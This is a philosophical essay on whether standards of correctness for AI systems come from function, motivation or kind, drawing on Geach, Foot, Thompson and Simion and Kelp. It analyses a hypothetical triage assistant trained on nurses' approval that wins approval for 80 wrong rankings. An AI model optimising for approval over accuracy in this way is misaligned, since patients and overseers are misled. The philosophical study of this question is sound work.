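# What Grounds Standards of Correctness for Artificial Agents: Function or Motivation

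## Standards of correctness and what could ground them

An artificial agent is a computer system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it with some independence, such as a program that books travel or writes and runs code. When people call such a system's translation wrong or its advice bad, they rely on a standard of correctness, which is a measure of whether something is done rightly or well. Philosophers have long disagreed about where these standards come from. Some look to the kind of thing being judged and what that kind is for, some to what the agent wants, and some to what it is to act at all. Their examples were mostly people, animals and tools. A trained AI system fits awkwardly among these because people make it for a purpose, as they make tools, but it behaves in ways that nobody explicitly programmed.

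Suppose a translation program turns a warning on a medicine bottle into a recommendation. A customer who complains might mean that the output is wrong by some standard, that the program is a defective one of its kind, or that the program had a reason to do otherwise. These claims are different, though everyday talk runs them together. An output can be wrong as long as there is a standard to compare it with. If the wind blows lettered tiles into the string "comittee", the result is a misspelling, but the wind is not defective. Whether the program is defective is a separate question from whether a given output is wrong, because a working translator may produce a wrong sentence from a misprinted original and a defective one may produce the right sentence by luck.

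Saying that something has a reason to act goes further than saying that it meets or fails a standard. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an agent's doing something, whether or not it moves the agent. A thermostat that sticks at thirty degrees is a bad thermostat, but hardly anyone would add that it has a reason to switch the heating off. An agent can also meet the standards of an activity and have good reason to give it up, as a skilled burglar may.

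### "Good" and its noun

To call something defective is to judge it as a member of a kind, and the British philosopher Peter Geach, in *Good and Evil* (1956), traced this to the logic of the word "good". He distinguished predicative adjectives, such as "red", from attributive ones, such as "good". A red car is red and is a car, and two people can find out these facts separately. I might see a patch of red in the distance while a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes sees that it is a car. We could not learn that it is a *good* car by combining two independent observations in this way. "Big" is also attributive, so a big flea is not a big animal. Geach held that nothing is simply good or bad, only a good or bad thing of some kind, even when the speaker leaves the context to supply the noun.

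Geach argued that "good" has a single meaning, even though the qualities that make a good knife would not make a good nurse. He compared it to "the square of", which has a single meaning although there is no one number by which we can multiply every number to get its square. Once we have the number, its square is fixed. Similarly, once we know what sort of thing a knife or a nurse is, we know what to look for in a good one. A person has to learn what hygrometers are for before knowing what a good one would be. The judgment does not depend on anyone's tastes, since someone bored by cricket can still tell a good batting wicket from a bad one if he understands the game.

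Geach's wider thesis, that "good" and "bad" always depend on a noun for their meaning, is open to doubt. A nuclear missile can be an excellent missile even though its existence is a bad thing, and it is hard to find a noun that sets the standard for this use of "bad". The objection does not affect the narrower point that when we criticize something as a poor specimen of its kind, the kind sets the standard.

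The choice of noun matters a good deal when judging whether a machine is good. Geach thought the words "thing" and "event" too empty to set any standard of goodness, and "system" looks nearly as empty. The same program may be a text predictor, a conversational assistant and a piece of hospital equipment, and it might be good as one and poor as another. People rarely dispute which noun applies to a knife. Geach himself admitted that the step from "man" to "good man" is much harder than the step from "knife" to "good knife", and an AI system may well be closer to the case of "man" than its status as a product suggests.

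Geach also saw that a verdict such as "this is a good knife" does not by itself guide anyone. It matters to someone who is choosing a knife. He held that the question "Why should I?" deserves an answer, and that the only relevant answer appeals to something the questioner wants.

### Standards that classify and standards with authority

Philippa Foot's *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972) supplied the examples that philosophers still use for the gap between a rule applying to someone and that person having a reason to follow it. We tell a traveller that he should take a certain train, and we take it back on learning that he is not going home after all. A club secretary tells a member that he should not bring ladies into the smoking room, and does not take it back on hearing that the member is resigning tomorrow and cares nothing for his reputation there. The rule applies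 to this member as it does to everyone else, but it does not follow that he has any reason to obey it, and Foot thought that such a man might be right to deny that he had one. Foot had presented the matter as a dilemma a year earlier, in *In Defence of the Hypothetical Imperative* (1971). Either people can create reasons by making up any silly rules and attaching a "should" that ignores everyone's desires, which is very hard to believe, or a "should" of that sort does not, on its own, imply a reason.

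Standards of correctness are easy to invent. Tristram McPherson's *Authoritatively Normative Concepts* (2016) introduces a rule that you must touch your nose while playing any chess move. It is clear what would count as keeping or breaking this rule, and most chess players in history have never kept it. The rule *classifies* their conduct as correct or incorrect and does nothing else. The rules of etiquette and of chess itself also classify, though people care about these rules. A standard has *authority*, by contrast, when falling short of it gives the agent itself a reason to do otherwise.

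Another of McPherson's cases shows that there is something beyond classifying. You conclude that morality requires you to stay and help, while prudence favours taking the money and running. You have both verdicts, but you still ask what you ought to do. If "ought" only meant "ought according to this or that standard", you would have nothing left to ask.

Two categories may be too few. Woods (2018), in *The Authority of Formality*, imagines "schmetiquette", a code that covers the same ground as etiquette but gives slightly different verdicts. Both codes classify behaviour, but only etiquette is in force among us, because we treat it as a guide and criticise people who flout it. Woods argues that this practice gives us reasons to respect etiquette, and that we have no such reasons to respect schmetiquette. His account helps explain why manners feel weightier than the nose-touching rule. Applying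 it to machines requires care, since a standard could be in force among the people who use a machine without being in force *for* the machine.

Some philosophers doubt that the idea of authority is clear enough to work with. McPherson and Plunkett (2024), in *The Fragmentation of Authoritative Normativity*, describe a boy named Jacob who writes down rules for anyone who enters his treehouse. Most people feel that they grasp the difference between what a visitor should do by Jacob's rules and what she really should do. The difference is hard to state because "ought" and "reason" can also be used relative to a set of rules. A lawyer offers legal reasons, and if the treehouse rules prescribe rhyme, then a guest ought, by those rules, to speak in rhyme. McPherson and Plunkett make a case, without endorsing it, that there are several equally good notions of authority, which can conflict. Finlay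 (2024), in *Beyond Normativity*, sees a deeper problem. He argues that whether a judgement seems authoritative to us depends on whose concerns we consider, which may be those of the person judging, the person judged, or the theorist observing them.

Finlay's point is useful here even to those who reject his theory. When an AI system gives a dangerous answer, its users and makers have plenty of reasons to care, and people can easily mistake these for the system's own reasons. Defining authority by the agent's own reasons focuses attention on the hardest question, which is whether the system itself has any reason to care.

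### The grounding question

To ground a standard is to explain what makes it apply to a thing, which is different from explaining how people know about it. A buyer may learn from the manual what temperature a refrigerator should hold, but this leaves open whether that temperature is right because the manual states it, because the makers intended it, or because it keeps milk from spoiling.

On a *functional* account, the standard for judging a thing comes from the ends or function of its kind. The kind may be a form of life, as in Foot's later work on plants and animals, an artefact with a purpose, or a social role such as a nurse's. Geach reasons this way about hygrometers, taking the standard for judging one from what it is for.

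On a *motivational* account, which has its roots in David Hume, an agent's reasons depend on what it wants, values or could be moved to do. The club member who cares about the club has a reason to keep its rules, but one who is leaving and does not care may have none. Whether a machine has reasons then depends on whether anything in it counts as wanting.

On a *constitutive* account, the standard comes from what it is to act or to be an agent. McPherson notes that a chess player can ignore the nose-touching rule without confusion, but someone who moves a knight diagonally and says she is playing chess but does not care about its rules leaves us puzzled. She can still give up chess, so constitutivists look for an activity that no agent can give up.

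Function is an obvious explanation of why something is a defective member of its kind, and motivation is an obvious explanation of why someone has a reason. The two accounts come into conflict when a defender of one claims that it explains both.

### How a language model comes to behave as it does

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each fragment (a word or part of one) that might come next. These probabilities depend on a vast collection of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, developers run the program over an enormous body of text. At each point they compare its probabilities with the fragment that actually follows, and an automatic procedure shifts the numbers slightly to make that fragment more probable. After a great many such shifts, the model can continue almost any kind of writing. A plausible continuation may not be helpful,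 however. On an exam paper, for example, a question is usually followed by another question rather than by its answer.

So developers add a second stage. They ask people to rate or compare the model's answers, then fit a separate program to those ratings so that it can estimate the rating people would give a new answer. This estimate is a number called the reward. The language model then produces new answers, the separate program scores them, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also use other sources of reward, such as automatic checks on whether code passes its tests, but human ratings are the simplest case.

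The second stage is a form of reinforcement learning, which Knoks and Slavkovik describe in general terms in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*. An agent moves between states of its environment by choosing actions and receives a reward at each step. A learning algorithm searches by trial and error for the policy (the rule for choosing an action in each state) that collects the most reward. They then ask which evaluative words this framework can support. An action is locally good if its reward is positive and locally bad if its reward is negative. It is right if it belongs to the best policy, even if its immediate reward is poor. A reward function therefore yields a working standard of correctness.

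Whether that standard is the agent's own is a separate question. Knoks and Slavkovik treat reward as the agent's self-interest, but only for illustration, taking textbook descriptions at face value. They hesitate to equate rewards with reasons because reasons come in different kinds, while rewards are bare numbers that can always be added up. They also point out that a second reward function could represent morality just as the first represents self-interest. If each added function gives another standard, the mere existence of a reward function seems to provide only a basis for classification.

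### The triage assistant

Suppose developers build a hospital assistant from a language model. Its job is to rank waiting patients by urgency. In training, nurses say whether they approve of sample rankings, and the more likely they are to approve a ranking, the higher the reward. The hospital later reviews 1,000 of the assistant's rankings. A ranking is correct if it matches the patients' actual medical urgency, which we assume a full examination afterwards reveals.

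| | Nurses approved | Nurses did not approve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ranking | 880 | 20 | 900 |
| Wrong ranking | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |

The assistant made 100 errors as measured by accuracy and 40 as measured by the nurses' approval. Only 20 rankings are errors on both measures, so approval is not just a more lenient version of the accuracy test. The nurses accepted 80 wrong rankings, perhaps because a quiet patient with a serious condition looked well enough to wait. They also rejected 20 correct rankings, perhaps because these placed someone calm above someone who was shouting. The two measures therefore disagree about 100 rankings.

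They can also disagree about what would be an improvement. Imagine that further training replaced those 20 unpopular but correct rankings with wrong ones that the nurses liked. Errors by approval would fall from 40 to 20, and errors by accuracy would rise from 100 to 120. (The reward is only an estimate of approval, so in practice it could part company with the nurses' real verdicts as well. The figures leave that complication out.)

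Everyone can accept that 100 rankings were wrong by the measure of medical urgency. Whether they show that the assistant is defective depends on what kind of thing it is, and the developers' purpose and the training signal give different error counts. The doctors have an excellent reason to want the 80 wrong rankings that the nurses approved changed. The table doesn't show whether the assistant has such a reason, so it remains open which of the two error counts, if either, reflects a standard of the assistant's own.

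## Goodness as a member of a living kind

An oak with shallow roots is a poor oak, even if nobody planted it and nobody wants its timber. Foot built a theory of ethics on judgements like this in *Natural Goodness* (2001). She uses "natural goodness" to mean the goodness a living thing has as a member of its life form. A life form is a kind of living thing, described by how its members characteristically live. She argued that we judge a person's character in the same basic way as we judge an oak's roots. This is a functional account, but an oak, unlike a tool, does not get its function from people. If Foot is right, some things have standards of their own that nobody imposed on them. Philosophers call the theory neo-Aristotelian because it revives an argument of Aristotle's.

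### Aristotle's function argument

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observes that people agree in calling the highest human good *eudaimonia*, usually translated as "happiness" or "flourishing", but disagree about what it is. He approaches the question by asking whether human beings have an *ergon*, which most translators render as "function". He says that the good of a flute player, a sculptor or anything else with an *ergon* lies in that *ergon*, so the human good should too, if human beings as such have one. He takes the human *ergon* to be the use of reason, because it is distinctive of humans, whereas plants also stay alive and animals also perceive things. He concludes that the human good is activity of the rational part of the soul in accordance with virtue, over a complete life.

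Baker (2015), in *The Concept of Ergon*, argues that an *ergon*, or "function", may be either an activity or a product, depending on the thing. The *ergon* of an eye is seeing, while that of a sculptor is a sculpture. In both cases it is the end for which the thing exists as the kind of thing it is. For a human being this end is a way of living. The definition does not require it to be useful to anyone else, so having a function in this sense does not make a person a tool.

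Aristotle's sculptor, however, has a function because she has taken up an occupation with a purpose. Nobody takes up being human, so we need another reason to think that the word "human" sets a standard as "sculptor" does.

### How descriptions of a kind set a standard

Thompson (1995), in *The Representation of Life*, draws on field guides and nature documentaries for an answer. He calls the thoughts expressed by sentences such as "the bobcat breeds in spring" *natural-historical judgements*, and gives their standard form as "the S is (or has, or does) F". These judgements describe a kind of animal rather than particular individuals. If disease kills the cubs that a documentary maker has been filming, she can switch to another family and keep the same commentary. The same switch would be dishonest in a film about one particular family.

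A natural-historical judgement can be true of a kind without being true of every member, or even of most. "The cat has four legs" remains true when a cat loses one. "The mayfly breeds shortly before dying" is true even though most mayflies die long before they can breed. These judgements also combine in a way that claims about majorities do not. From "the S is F" and "the S is G" we may infer that the S is both F and G, but if 60 animals out of 100 have one trait and 60 have another, as few as 20 may have both. If we keep joining true judgements about a kind, we will eventually reach a description that is true of the kind but fits no individual that ever lived.

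Thompson distinguishes these judgements from claims about what happens in normal conditions, as "water is a liquid" seems to be. He says the conditions in that case are normal for us, since ice and steam are equally natural states of water. But if bobcats breed only at certain altitudes, after their bodies release a certain hormone, describing these conditions tells us more about how bobcats live.

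Natural-historical judgements allow us to evaluate individuals by a simple inference:

1. The S is F.
2. This S is not F.
3. So this S is defective in that it is not F.

This differs from a rule for calling things odd: most As are F, this A is not F, so this A is odd. The owner of an odd A can reasonably object that the other As have little to do with hers. Thompson thinks that the life form has everything to do with the individual, because we rely on it even to describe what the individual is doing. A bacterium reproduces when it divides, but when a cell in a condor divides in the same way, the condor is growing or maintaining itself. We cannot tell which is happening from the chemistry alone. Someone who sees an animal as feeding or breeding has therefore already drawn on some understanding of its kind, and the standard for judging the animal comes from that same understanding.

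A sceptic may suspect that the first premise already contained the standard, and that "the horse has four legs" only means that horses ought to have four legs. But "ought" has more than one sense. We might sometimes agree that every cockroach ought to be killed, and that "ought" depends on human purposes. To exclude this sense, we have to say that a horse ought to have four legs *considering what it is*, which refers again to its kind. On this view, facts about the life form explain what its members ought to be like, not the reverse.

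### Traits that play a part

Foot thought this was not enough to pick out the judgements that support evaluation. Her example, which Moosavi also uses in *Neo-Aristotelian naturalism as ethical naturalism*, compares the male peacock's brightly coloured tail with the blue patch on a blue tit's head. Bright tails attract mates, so a peacock with a drab one is defective. A tit without the patch is merely unusual if the patch does nothing for blue tits. Foot therefore required that the trait play a part in the life of the kind, which for plants and animals means contributing to self-maintenance or reproduction.

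With this requirement in place, we can work through the case of a deer:

1. The deer escapes predators by running fast.
2. Running fast plays a part in the deer's life, since it keeps deer alive.
3. This deer is slow.
4. So this deer is defective in respect of its speed.

A slow deer is defective even if it survives while the swiftest runs ahead of the herd and into a hunter's trap. As Levy (2009) points out in *Philippa Foot's Theory of Natural Goodness*, the evaluation depends on the general role of speed in the life of the species. A useful substitute for speed does not remove the defect either. Land (2019), in *Function and Goodness in the Work of Philippa Foot*, discusses a deer that evades predators by camouflage. It stays alive, but not in the way that deer do, so on Foot's scheme its colouring contributes only by accident. A trait also need not benefit its owner. A honeybee that does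 not sting is defective, even though stinging protects the hive rather than the bee.

The life form also determines what is good *for* the individual. The trap is bad for the deer because it stops the deer from living as deer do. Lott (2018), in *Foot's Grammar of Goodness*, considers an apparent exception. Zoo wolves seem better off than wild ones because keepers feed them, although being fed by keepers is no part of a wolf's life. Lott answers that we call the food healthy because it suits a wolf's digestion, and that wolves that never hunt are to that extent worse off. In this theory, then, the life form provides both the standard for a good wolf and the measure of what harms or helps one.

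### From animals to human beings

Foot extends the theory to people by treating practical reason, the ability to work out what to do and act accordingly, as a capacity of the human life form, like sight or memory. We already judge sight by species. A person who cannot see a tomato change color as it ripens has defective sight, but a house cat with the same limitation does not. Thompson suggests that there could likewise be other kinds of reasoning animal with different standards of sound reasoning. The claim that human beings reason about what to do remains true even if some individuals never develop the ability, just as cats are sighted animals although some are born blind.

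If justice is part of how human beings live together, then a man who gives no weight to his promises when deciding what to do is reasoning badly as a human being. Foot concludes that vice is a natural defect of the will. She claims that the same pattern of evaluation applies to a foolish action and to a pale, spindly geranium, though Thompson admits that the action's link to the human life form is far more complicated than the geranium's link to its own.

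Rosalind Hursthouse, another leading neo-Aristotelian, gave the standard more content in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999). We evaluate a social animal, she says, by whether its parts, operations, actions and emotions serve four ends in the way characteristic of its species. These ends are:

- the survival of the individual;
- the continuance of the species;
- characteristic freedom from pain and characteristic enjoyment;
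- the good functioning of the social group.

A wolf that eats what the pack kills but never joins the hunt does badly at supporting its pack, however well it does at keeping itself alive.

Rationality changes how the four ends apply to human beings. Wolves cannot consider whether they should hunt in packs, but human beings can examine a practice, find it cruel or pointless, and give it up. Hursthouse says that the characteristic human way of going on "is a rational way". We therefore cannot find out how people should live by recording what most of them do. Someone who decides for good reasons not to have children has not failed as a human being, even though the continuance of the species is one of the four ends.

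Foot departs further from the animal model. As Land emphasises, she holds that human good is *sui generis* and includes more than survival and reproduction. People who could not learn a language, follow a story or laugh at a joke might still survive and have children, but she thinks they would be deprived. This is surely right, but it makes the theory harder to check. We can investigate whether deep roots help an oak survive and reproduce. Land doubts that we have any comparable way to establish what contributes to an end as open as the human good.

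Moosavi accepts a related limit. Neo-Aristotelians can deny that cruelty is a virtue by arguing that it is incompatible with sound practical reason. But to show this, they need ordinary ethical arguments about what we have reason to do, and the theory of life forms does not supply them. The theory may explain what sort of fact makes a person good without giving us a way to identify good people.

### A standard that does not depend on desire

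The inference from kind to defect does not depend on what the individual wants. Shallow roots are a defect in an oak even though oaks want nothing. The inference does not depend on the observer's wishes either. Foot says that we can evaluate a living thing "with no reference to our interests or desires".

The claim is bolder for human beings, because people have desires and might appeal to them. A man may say that he has no wish to be just and that justice therefore gives him no reason to act. Foot once thought such a man might be right but later changed her mind, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* notes. In *Natural Goodness* she rejects both the view that rationality is the pursuit of self-interest and the view that it is the fulfilment of desire. She also thinks it is a mistake to settle on a theory of rational action first and then try to fit justice and charity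 into it. If responding to considerations of justice is part of reasoning well as a human being, the man's indifference is a defect in him and does not excuse him.

Here the functional account tries to explain reasons as well as defects, and critics have challenged this. As Moosavi describes the worry, a person can agree that some way of life is characteristic of her species and still ask why she should live that way. Neo-Aristotelians reply that she must use her practical reason to ask the question, and that practical reason is a human capacity like any other. She can challenge any particular description of human good, but only by using human reasoning.

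The reply is right that we can only reflect with the minds we have, but it does not obviously follow that the standards of our species give us our reasons. Moosavi concedes that the analogy with eyesight is limited, because evaluations of eyesight do not give us reasons the way evaluations of reasoning do. A short-sighted man who is happy with a blurred view of the hills has defective eyes, but he may have no reason to correct them.

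### The microbe that is good of its kind

A different challenge is that living kinds set some standards of good and bad, but not all of them. Mark Murphy imagined a lesser god who designs a being to be ignorant, so that acquiring knowledge would be a defect in it. Even so, its ignorance does not seem admirable. Chan (2022), in *An Ebola-Like Microbe and The Limits of Kind-Based Goodness*, thinks this example fails because a function in Aristotle's sense is an activity, and ignorance is only the lack of something.

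Chan replaces the ignorant being with a microbe that spreads and kills as effectively as Ebola. Viruses depend on their hosts' metabolism, and people dispute whether they are alive, so Chan stipulates that his microbe has its own metabolism. It evades its victim's defences and then destroys the blood vessels. At least one of its functions is destruction for its own sake, not for food or reproduction. A microbe that does this well is good of its kind. Chan thinks we can see that it is still bad, and that its badness therefore has another source.

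A defender of Foot might deny that destruction could be a living thing's end, since Foot ties the functions of plants and animals to self-maintenance and reproduction. Chan answers that Foot already allows humans further ends. If humans can have the end of acting on reasons, some possible creature might have the end of pleasure or beauty, and Chan sees no principled way to exclude destruction.

A better defence draws on Micah Lott's work on elephant seals, whose males fight over mates, sometimes to the death. Lott argues that judgements of natural goodness are made from within a life form and never depend on whether it is good that the life form is as it is. To think that a benevolent designer would have arranged things differently is to look at the life form "from without". A kind person may still wish that the seals lived less violently, because benevolence is a human virtue. In the same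 way, we can call the microbe bad from the standpoint of a good human being without calling it defective.

Chan has two answers. He first compares his microbe with an actual Ebola virus that causes the same suffering. A benevolent person, understood as someone who wants to reduce suffering, should object to both equally, yet Chan finds the microbe worse because it destroys for destruction's sake. This is not very persuasive. We condemn people who destroy in this way because they are malicious, but a microbe has no intentions and so no malice. Once we remember this, the judgement that it is worse than the virus loses much of its appeal.

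His second answer is stronger. Neo-Aristotelians have argued that we need the life form to understand a living thing and to say when it is defective. They have not shown that this is the only standpoint from which anything can be good or bad. Chan accepts that the standards of a thing's kind are *part* of what makes it good. The microbe example therefore does not undermine the idea of natural defect. The microbe is like a nuclear missile that is excellent as a missile but whose existence is bad. A standard can be a thing's own even when everyone else has good reason to stop the thing from meeting it.

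### The objection from evolutionary biology

The theory describes living things in terms of what their traits are for, and biology has its own way of doing this. On one widely held view, the function of a trait is the past effect that explains why organisms with the trait survived and reproduced. Hearts have the function of pumping because pumping kept the ancestors of today's animals alive. Millum (2006), in *Natural Goodness and Natural Evil*, argues that Ruth Millikan's version of this view explains our talk of functions better than Foot and Thompson's account does, and that we should defer to Millikan's where the two conflict.

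If he is right, the ethical part of the theory faces a problem. Hostility to strangers may well have helped some of our ancestors leave more children than their neighbours, so a standard based on reproductive success could count xenophobia as a human excellence.

Neo-Aristotelians respond that they were never making claims about evolution, and that "the bobcat breeds in spring" is not a hypothesis about the bobcat's past. According to *The Grammar of Goodness in Foot's Ethical Naturalism*, Foot uses "species" in its everyday sense, not the specialised sense of evolutionary theory. William Harvey's work offers some support for keeping the two apart. He did not need to know how hearts had evolved to work out that they circulate the blood, which he did more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory.

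This shows that the everyday judgements are different, but not that we should trust them. To show that we should, neo-Aristotelians need Thompson's argument that we cannot recognise something as alive without drawing on an idea of its life form. According to Moosavi, some of them add that biologists must do so too, because they have to identify an organism and what counts as its reproducing before they can ask how natural selection shaped it. The philosopher Tim Lewens has replied that even if we have to think in terms of life forms, they may be only a device for organising what we observe. This reply threatens the theory's chief attraction, because if life forms are our device, the standard for judging an oak comes partly from us.

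Suppose the camouflaged deer's descendants inherit its colouring and flourish, until most deer escape predators by hiding. At some point "the deer hides" will presumably become true of the kind. On an evolutionary account, the colouring acquired its function roughly when hiding began to explain why deer with that colouring kept reproducing. The neo-Aristotelian cannot appeal to numbers and has ruled out appealing to evolutionary history, so it is hard to say what is left apart from our sense of how deer live.

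Neo-Aristotelians claim that we have a further source of knowledge about the human life form. Thompson's *Apprehending Human Form* (2007) argues that we do not learn about this form solely by observing specimens, because each of us can think of it as the form that I bear. That would explain why biologists cannot simply announce what human virtue is. But it helps little when two people who both know human life in this first-person way disagree about what it requires.

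### One form of evaluation or several

Crane and Sandler (2017), in *Natural, Artifactual, and Moral Goodness*, agree with Foot that moral judgements resemble judgements about plants and animals, but explain the resemblance differently. They argue that in both we evaluate something as a member of a kind, and the kind shapes the standard. They call this *kind evaluation*. We also evaluate toasters this way, but that doesn't make judging toasters a branch of judging plants. The varieties of kind evaluation differ in the source of their standards. The standard for an organism comes from the way of life of its biological kind, while the standard for an artefact comes largely from the intentions and expectations of designers and users. Crane and Sandler hold that moral standards have a different source from natural ones, so moral evaluation is a variety of kind evaluation but not of natural evaluation.

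More than one of these standards can apply to the same animal. Judith Jarvis Thomson used the example of a guide dog. Crane and Sandler treat guide dogs much like artefacts, because our intentions largely determine what makes a good one. A healthy dog that chases every squirrel may be a good dog but a bad guide dog. Training her not to do this would make her a better guide dog, but not necessarily a better dog.

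Neo-Aristotelians can reply that human practical reason is a natural capacity whose standards depend on our life form, as those of eyesight do. Even if this is true of humans, Crane and Sandler have another reason to separate morality from biology. They note that non-human moral agents are possible, including artificially intelligent ones, so the kinds we evaluate morally cannot be biological categories. Neo-Aristotelians such as Foot can allow for rational creatures of other species, each with its own form of practical reason, but they have more trouble with an agent that belongs to no species. Either their theory does not cover such an agent, or the agent's standards come from something other than a life form, as Crane and Sandler would expect.

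### What the theory requires of a thing

Biology textbooks often list signs of life such as organisation, growth, response to stimuli and reproduction. Complexity alone does not make something alive, since a fresh corpse is nearly as organised as the animal was. Thompson argues that no such list can define life, because we must know something's life form before we can tell what counts as growth or reproduction in it. For Thompson, an organism is an individual that falls under a life form, so a judgement about an individual, "this S is F", depends on judgements about what the S, as a kind, is or does. Foot adds that the traits we evaluate must play a part in the life characteristic of that kind.

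The traits must also be for the sake of something. We could call people who touch trees "tree-touchers", but as Foot observed, this would not give us good and bad tree-touchers, because touching trees has no characteristic point. Land interprets Foot as saying that the point of a living thing's traits lies in its capacity to benefit. Watering a dry oak does the oak itself some good, whereas oiling a hinge does good only to the people who use the door.

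Finally, the description of the life form must be true independently of anyone's purposes or beliefs. Thompson says that even if a god had created an animal to provide a riverbank with pink fur, that plan would have no place in an account of what the animal's parts and activities are for. He contrasts life forms with artefacts and techniques in this respect, since a technique for baking bread exists only if somebody has thought of it, whereas many life forms exist that nobody has noticed.

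"The triage assistant ranks patients by urgency" has the same grammar as "the bobcat breeds in spring", and an assistant that puts a dying patient last seems defective in much the same way as a bobcat that cannot breed. But bobcats bred in spring before there was anyone to describe them, whereas the sentence about the assistant sets a standard because developers wanted something that would rank patients by urgency. Unless a machine could have a life form after all, the assistant's standard must come from something other than a life form.

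## Standards from an artefact's function or role

Unlike the bobcat, the triage assistant has a designer, and somebody pays to keep it running. Each of these facts offers a way to say what the assistant is for. A thing's *design function* is what its makers intend it to do. Its *etiological function* is a past effect of things of its kind that explains why there are still such things. Hearts have this kind of function in Millum's argument, and tools can have one too. Manufacturers still make knives because earlier knives cut things, so cutting is both the design function and the etiological function of knives.

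### How a function makes malfunction possible

We can call a thing defective because it can have a function that it is unable to perform. This is easy to see with design functions, since makers often fail to achieve what they intend. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, mention the Museum of Failed Inventions, which is full of objects that have design functions but were never successful. An etiological function requires past success, though not necessarily by the individual that has the function. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, because earlier hearts pumped it. The first knife had a design function but no etiological one, because there were no earlier knives.

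A thing can work properly without fulfilling its function. For Simion and Kelp, a thing with an etiological function works properly when it works in the way that reliably fulfils that function in normal conditions. A healthy heart on a surgeon's tray may beat at the right rate but pump nothing, because it has no blood vessels attached. Similarly, a translation program that works properly may produce a wrong translation because the original has a misprint. A functional account can therefore distinguish a wrong output from a defective system.

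Design and history can also set different norms for the same object. A knife designed with a blade that folds under pressure works as its designer intended when it folds, but not in the way a knife must work to cut. Simion and Kelp hold that the etiological norms, which come from the object's history, override the design norms in such cases. They argue that the most important thing for anything with a function is to fulfil it reliably, and following a bad plan does not achieve this. Designers usually learn from such failures and change the plan.

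### Obligations from functions

Simion and Kelp use functions to explain what makes an AI system trustworthy. Companies and governments publish lists of features such a system should have, including safety, fairness and explainability, but the lists do not explain why these features belong on them. Philosophers have often explained people's trustworthiness by their psychology. Annette Baier, for instance, thought that a trustworthy person meets her commitments out of goodwill towards those who trust her. This requirement is too demanding for machines, since we can apparently tell a trustworthy self-driving car from an untrustworthy one without knowing whether it has a will.

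Katherine Hawley holds that being trustworthy is a matter of avoiding unfulfilled commitments. Her view looks easier to apply, since we might treat a program's design plan as a list of its commitments, but a program can follow its plan and still be untrustworthy. Suppose someone designs a cancer-detecting program to crash whenever it encounters an ordinary tumour. The program follows its plan when it crashes, but nobody should trust it to detect cancer.

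Simion and Kelp conclude that being trustworthy is being disposed to fulfil one's obligations, and that an AI system's obligations come from its design function, its etiological function or both. They define three notions:

- A system is *maximally trustworthy* with regard to a task if and only if it has a maximally strong disposition to meet the obligations that its functional norms give it to do that task.
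- Its *degree* of trustworthiness with regard to the task is higher the closer it comes to that maximum.
- "This system is trustworthy" is true in a given conversation if and only if the system comes close enough to the maximum, across the relevant tasks, to pass a threshold that the conversation sets.

The conversation determines which tasks matter and how strong the disposition has to be. Someone who calls George a trustworthy babysitter is referring to the tasks of watching and feeding the children. The speaker's interests also make a difference, so a physician's patients and her hospital's investors may have different tasks in mind when they call her trustworthy.

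The crashing program now gets the right verdict. It meets its design norms, but it fails its etiological ones, because programs of its type continue to exist partly because they recognise tumours. Simion and Kelp explain the features on the published lists by similar reasoning, which we can set out in three steps:

1. Systems of a certain type continue to exist because they do something beneficial.
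2. So a system of that type ought to work in the way that reliably does this in normal conditions.
3. If working in that way involves being safe, the system ought to be safe.

The same steps make explainability an obligation for some systems and not for others. Someone who is refused a mortgage needs to know why to improve her credit score, so credit-scoring systems plausibly have a functional obligation to be explainable. Cancer-detecting systems often have no such obligation to patients, because the function of an explanation is to produce understanding, and laypeople would understand little of a complicated diagnosis however much it was explained.

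This improves on a bare list because it explains why a feature might matter for one system and not for another. But the argument depends heavily on its first step. Although applicants would benefit from explanations, banks buy credit-scoring systems to predict who will default. Unless the explanations help to account for the systems' continued existence, the obligation to provide them does not follow from the systems' etiological function.

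### What training selects

The triage assistant's design function is to be accurate, but training strengthened whatever won the nurses' approval. If training can give a system an etiological function, winning approval is the obvious candidate for the assistant's.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares training with evolution. In a language model, the function of a particular arrangement of the adjustable numbers depends on how it helps to reduce the error measured in training. The comparison is imperfect, because evolution works on populations that reproduce, whereas training repeatedly adjusts a single set of numbers. But both explain a present feature by its past effects. For example, the assistant places quiet patients low because doing so earned reward in the past.

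Suppose a hospital counts the assistant as trustworthy only if it does what it ought to do at least 95% of the time, a rough guide to how strongly it is disposed to do so. Of its 1,000 rankings, 900 were correct and the nurses approved 960, so it fails if it ought to be accurate but passes if it ought to win approval. If etiological norms override design norms, the hospital should call the assistant trustworthy and count the 80 wrong rankings that the nurses approved as cases of it working well.

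Simion and Kelp could resist this conclusion, because in their examples the relevant history is that of a *type* of artefact. Hospitals may keep buying triage assistants because assistants of this type rank patients accurately, whatever happened when developers trained this one. But this requires hospitals to notice how accurate the rankings are. If they renew their contracts whenever the nurses seem happy, the history of the type also favours approval. A wholly new type of system, moreover, has no such history.

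The argument for the override also has a gap. In the knife and cancer program examples, design and history imply the same purpose but different ways of achieving it, and it makes sense to prefer the way that succeeds. In the triage case they imply different purposes, and the fact that one way of working reliably achieves its purpose is no reason to prefer that purpose to the other.

Even after we settle which history matters, that history may not pick out a single function. Frogs snap at flies, but they also snap at other small dark things that move past them. If the specks around ancestral frogs were nearly always flies, it is unclear whether natural selection favoured a mechanism for catching flies or one for catching dark specks. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) reports Jerry Fodor's 1990 complaint that the two functions seem biologically identical if all and only flies are small, dark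 flying things. The choice affects what counts as an error, since a frog that swallows a lead pellet has made a mistake if the function is to catch flies, but not if it is to catch dark specks.

Philosophers mostly discuss this as a problem for *teleosemantics*, the theory that what a mental state represents depends on its function. One response is to ask which feature made the causal difference. Elliott Sober imagined a sorting toy that lets only the smallest balls fall to the bottom. The smallest balls all happen to be green, so the toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small. Catching flies helped frogs because flies are food, not because they are dark. But the flies' colour and movement set off the frog's snap, and some theorists, such as Karen Neander, tie what a perceptual state represents to the features of the environment that it has the function of responding to.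 The flies' food value and their appearance are both causes, at different points in the process, so this test does not decide between them.

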